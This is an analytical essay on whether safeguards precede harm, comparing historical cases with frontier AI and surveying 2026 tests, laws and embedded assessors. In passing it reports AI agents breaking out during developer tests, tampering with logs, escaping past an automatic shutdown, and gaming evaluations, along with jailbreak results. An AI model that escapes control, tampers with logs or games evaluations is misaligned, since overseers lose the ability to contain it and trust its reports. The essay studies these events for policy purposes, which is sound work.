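| Break-ins during OpenAI's tests | April 2025 | before July 2026 | August 2026 | July 2026 | lagged by about 5 weeks |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | 2025 | 2025 | August 2026 | January 2026 | lagged by at least 7 months |

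The length of the warning explains little about whether safeguards come first. Specialists had known about memory errors for sixteen years when the Morris worm appeared, and they still had no general defence, while the biologists went from a worried telephone call to a pause in only three years.

In four of the six rows where safeguards lagged, a safeguard already existed when the harm occurred, but the people responsible had not installed it. An army of engineers arriving to invent something, as John Carmack imagines, would have helped little in those cases. The exceptions are AI hacking and the Comet, whose designers did not know that they needed a better test.

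### Six conditions

Six conditions might explain why some safeguards came first:

- People agreed on how the harm would happen.
- They could estimate when it would happen.
- The builder would bear most of the loss.
- Early failures were small and left evidence to study.
- Only a few people or organisations had to agree.
- Someone could enforce a delay.

The scores below are judgements. The three frontier AI cases share the last row because they concern the same few companies.

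| Case | Mechanism agreed | Date estimated | Builder bore the loss | Small failures to study | Few actors | Enforceable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet (lagged) | no | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Therac-25 (lagged) | partly | no | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Memory errors (lagged) | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Year 2000 bug (led) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Quantum-resistant web encryption (ahead so far) | yes | partly | partly | no | yes | no |
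| Recombinant DNA (led) | no | no | partly | no | yes | partly |
| Frontier AI | partly | no | partly | yes, so far | partly | partly |

Some of these scores are debatable. For instance, thousands of organisations had to repair the year 2000 bug, but each could do most of the work without waiting for the others. Their number therefore mattered less than it would in an arms race. Auditors could also insist on repairs, even though nobody could delay 1 January 2000.

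No single condition separates the two groups. But in all three older cases where safeguards lagged, nobody could say when the harm would come, and the builder would not bear most of the loss. The year 2000 bug is the only case that clearly had both a known date and a builder who would bear most of the loss.

Small failures that people can study were at least as common where safeguards came late as where they came first. That makes sense, because a failure has to happen before people can learn from it. Studying failures helped engineers fix the Comet and build defences against memory errors, but only after the harm. The year 2000 bug is an exception because engineers could cause the failure harmlessly by setting a clock forward. Software engineers rely heavily on having small failures to study, but this seems to be a better reason to expect repairs than to expect early safeguards.

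The power to stop a technology did not help when officials misunderstood the danger. The British minister could ground the Comet at any time, but he let it fly again in March 1954 because his advisers had blamed fire for an earlier crash. The companies that understood memory errors had little reason to pay for the fix, so their understanding did not help either.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, sorts a wider set of cases in a similar way. It argues that society needs enough knowledge to see what to do about a risk and enough control to do it, and that strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other. In its example of recombinant DNA, biologists knew very little about the danger, but they could stop their research because they formed a small, close network that depended on public money.

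The safeguards that came first seem to have done so in two kinds of situations. With the year 2000 bug and web encryption, engineers understood the failure and had at least a rough deadline. With recombinant DNA, a few people could prevent the hazard by giving up a small part of their work.

### How frontier AI scores

People agree on how AI hacking does harm, because they can watch a model break into a test system. They agree less about biological weapons, since even Anthropic struggled to tell how much a model helps a beginner. They disagree most about AI systems that might pursue their own aims. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that controlling a risk tends to be harder and slower when the way it causes harm is newly identified, and that the newness of the technology is a weaker predictor. If that holds for AI, developers should find it easier to guard against familiar crimes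 committed with AI than against a model that deceives them.

Nobody can give a reliable date for most of the dangers. Organisations can use Mosca's inequality to check whether they have started changing their encryption early enough, but it requires an estimate of when the threat will arrive. Specialists use qubit counts to make that estimate for quantum computers, and AI has no equivalent. The speed of progress is easier to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. At that rate, a safeguard that takes two years to build would have to work on models that score eight times as high as those its designers had in mind.

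Builders bear part of the loss when their systems fail. OpenAI gave up weeks of training after the Hugging Face incident, but Hugging Face was the company that was broken into. The failures so far have been small enough to study, although some agents tried to tamper with their logs, and a worse failure might leave a poorer record.

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, which once made frontier AI look a little like molecular biology in 1974. But developers of open-weight models now follow within months, and in the race model, each additional team makes every team less careful. The US government has enforced a delay using export controls, a trade power, which led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. No American law sets out when the government should hold a model back on safety grounds.

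On these scores, frontier AI looks more like the Therac-25 than like any case in which safeguards came first. It also shares both features of the older cases in which safeguards came late. This is a reason for concern, but it is weak evidence for a forecast because the scores are coarse and there are few cases.

### Why eight cases give no base rate

These cases are not a random sample, because a disaster produces inquiries, lawsuits and books, while a danger that an engineer removes at the design stage may leave only a line in an old document. Suppose engineers deal with 80 out of 100 hazards in time and 20 too late. If historians write about 15 of the late ones and only 5 of the others, safeguards will have come late in 75% of the published cases but only 20% of all cases.

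Other biases make safeguards look better than they are. A hazard that was never real, as recombinant DNA largely turned out to be, looks the same in the table as one that a safeguard prevented. Cases marked "ahead so far" may still end badly.

Even a random sample of eight cases would be too small to show much about how often safeguards come first, or under what conditions. If safeguards came first in four of the eight, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Six conditions, each scored only yes or no, can combine in 64 ways, so many different rules would fit a few cases equally well.

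### Studies of the lag

Researchers have measured the delay between warning and action most thoroughly for pollution. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), experts on each hazard identified the first credible warning, the authorities' response, and the resulting costs and benefits. The agency dates the first reports of injury from radiation to 1896, the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, and a similar warning about CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, to 1974. According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.*, the United States banned asbestos 126 years after the first warning about it.

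But every case in that study was a warning that people had ignored. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary and received none they considered suitable. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* notes that the editors suggested the year 2000 bug as a possible future case.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later looked for such examples. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm and confirmed four, including the American response to swine flu in 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. They conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their definition is strict, though, because it counts only alarms that led to regulation and that scientists later rejected with high confidence,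 which excludes scares that regulators rightly ignored.

Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi (2025), in *Time lags in environmental governance*, reviewed 101 publications. They cite United Nations figures for the time between the first scientific paper on a problem and global action:

| Problem | Years |
|---|---|
| Damage to the ozone layer | 13 |
| DDT, mercury and the industrial chemicals called PCBs | 55 to 58 |
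| Climate change | up to 100 |

Most of these substances were already in wide use when scientists discovered the harm, so the figures may not apply to a technology whose critics spoke up early.

Cars provide good data on how long a safeguard takes to come into general use after it is invented. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) tracks equipment across the American fleet. Electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, first appeared in 1995 models. The government required it on new light vehicles from September 2011, but the institute doesn't expect 95% of registered vehicles to offer it until 2034. Systems that warn of a collision or brake automatically first appeared in 2000 models and should reach 95% in 2044.

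AI companies can avoid much of that delay because they run their main models on their own computers. They can turn on a classifier for every customer at once, much as browser makers did with new encryption. They can't do this for open-weight models, and old downloaded copies don't wear out as cars do.

For technology in general, there is little evidence on how often safeguards come before danger. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes written in 2013, says that few researchers have compiled data on how long governments take to regulate an innovation. Its own rough estimates are about 30 years for computer hacking and more than 5 for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. Researchers don't seem to have published any count of how often safeguards came first in a set of hazards chosen without knowing how they turned out. Without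 such a count, nobody can say whether safeguards usually come first.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave a reason to expect safeguards to come late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people discover the harm, they have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

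The Comet fits the first half of the dilemma, but the year 2000 bug fits only the second half, because Robert Bemer and others had foreseen the need for four-digit years, which would have been far easier to adopt in the 1960s than in the 1990s. Memory errors are similar. In both cases people knew about the problem early and did not act. That needs a different remedy from ignorance, since better forecasting would not have helped much.

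The dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich democracies have brought many dangers under control since 1980, often because a new product did harm in a familiar way. Regulators could measure a new engine's exhaust without understanding the engine. Even in these easier cases, millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone cleaned them up. The article adds that catching up later counts as success only if nature can recover.

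Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. Software engineers already work this way when they release a change to a few users and keep the old version ready. Anthropic corrected its release of Fable 5 within days. A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the ability to correct its release.

### Five tests for frontier AI

The expectation that safeguards come first is a forecast, so somebody should be able to check it. The absence of a catastrophe is a poor check, because a rare disaster may simply not have happened yet. Five other results would be more informative:

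| Test | Evidence for the expectation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | dated records show safeguards running before a model reaches a capability threshold | a model reaches the threshold while its safeguards are unfinished |
| Coverage | every leading developer has safeguards in place | one of them releases a model without safeguards, including as open weights |
| Internal use | controls protect training and testing from the first run | controls arrive only at release or after an incident |
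| Strength | outside experts with months to try find no reliable way past the safeguards | experts get past them in hours or days |
| Duration | protection lasts until defenders have repaired most of what the model could attack | an unprotected model of equal ability arrives first |

The timing, coverage and internal use tests check whether builders install safeguards early enough. The strength test checks whether the safeguards work, and the duration test checks whether they give other people time to prepare.

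The coverage test is strict because a person looking for dangerous help can choose the least careful developer. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all ten were ready would be about 60%.

The timing test also needs a rule for unclear results. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes fisheries research by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows how many fish are left, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimate and people catch too many. AI companies face a similar temptation when test results are ambiguous. The safest rule is the one Anthropic used for ASL-3, under which a developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability must act as if the model has it. Somebody should also fix the thresholds in advance, since Anthropic has revised its own several times.

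### The latest measurements

The best result on timing concerns biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025) records that three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help somebody make such weapons. For hacking, serious harm came before safeguards, contrary to what engineers expect.

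Coverage is improving in companies' written plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as before 2025. But companies follow their frameworks to varying degrees, and outsiders find it hard to check whether they do, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky tasks in one outside test, and that alone is enough to fail the coverage test for 2026.

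Specialised biology software has much less protection. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report's second edition, gives these figures:

- Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, which is about 11 tools.
- Of the best-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse.
- Of those high-risk tools, 61.5% were fully open source.

Together, the last two figures mean that about 14% of the best tools were both risky and free for anyone to copy. These tools are narrower than frontier models and take more expertise to use, but they show that careful practices at a few large companies can be far from common elsewhere.

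Both companies failed the internal-use test in the first half of 2026. They have since added controls, but OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed when an agent escaped again in September.

The UK AI Security Institute has the best figures on the strength of safeguards across several developers. Its testers needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak in earlier tests and several hours in later ones, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). If the earlier time was ten minutes, the later one would be a little under seven hours. That is real progress, but a person prepared to spend months on a weapon could spare seven hours, if they had the testers' skill and the company did not notice. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that every system tested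 could still be bypassed in some way. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that protection also varies substantially between developers and between types of misuse.

Those results are a year old. In June 2026 bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which suggests safeguards have continued to improve, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the testers had different skills and access. Tests of the models themselves have become less trustworthy. BISI warns that models can game evaluations, so a developer might believe a model is below a threshold when it isn't.

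The result of the duration test depends on the defender. Open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind frontier models at hacking. That lag gave Mozilla time to repair Firefox, but it was probably too short for much of the open-source software that volunteers maintain.

### Laws, promises and outside assessors

A rule can require a company to have safeguards before it releases a model, or only to tell people what it has done. Most of the current rules, especially in the United States, are about telling people:

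| Measure | Main requirements | Can it keep an unsafe model off the market? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | no |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | similar rules, with annual independent audits from 2028 | no |
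| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models | yes, in the EU |
| White House accord, with deadlines from 31 December 2026 | hire auditors and adopt internal standards | no, because it is voluntary |

The payments news site The Paypers summarises the three state laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An audit can reveal that a company has not installed the safeguards it promised, which a published framework alone can't do.

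The penalties differ greatly. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August. For a developer with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be 0.01% of revenue for a first violation in New York and 3%, or $300 million, in Europe.

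The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which is the nearest equivalent in AI to the British minister's power to ground the Comet. But this power may not apply to the danger that materialised in 2026. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the act's exemption for research covers companies' internal tests.

In the United States, the most recent commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. On 3 December they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

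| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| end of December 2026 | set up its own model-safety team, appoint an auditor from outside and publish a schedule for technical controls |
| end of January 2027 | adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance |

The minimum standards come closest to requiring safeguards. The other items put people, plans and meetings in place, which may lead to safeguards later. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline.

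The history of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, is a reason to be cautious about voluntary promises. *Boundaries, Limits, Global Threats* (2026) lists authorities' long reliance on voluntary industry measures as one of four reasons they acted so late. AI companies have already done more than the law requires, for example by adding classifiers against biological weapons, but they can also withdraw voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

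Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside assessors work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. All four publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

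These assessors can't stop a release, but they can see when a safeguard began to run and whether it covers internal use, so they could supply evidence that outsiders can't collect. METR's earlier investigation of Anthropic has already helped, since preparing for it led the company to discover its January break-in.
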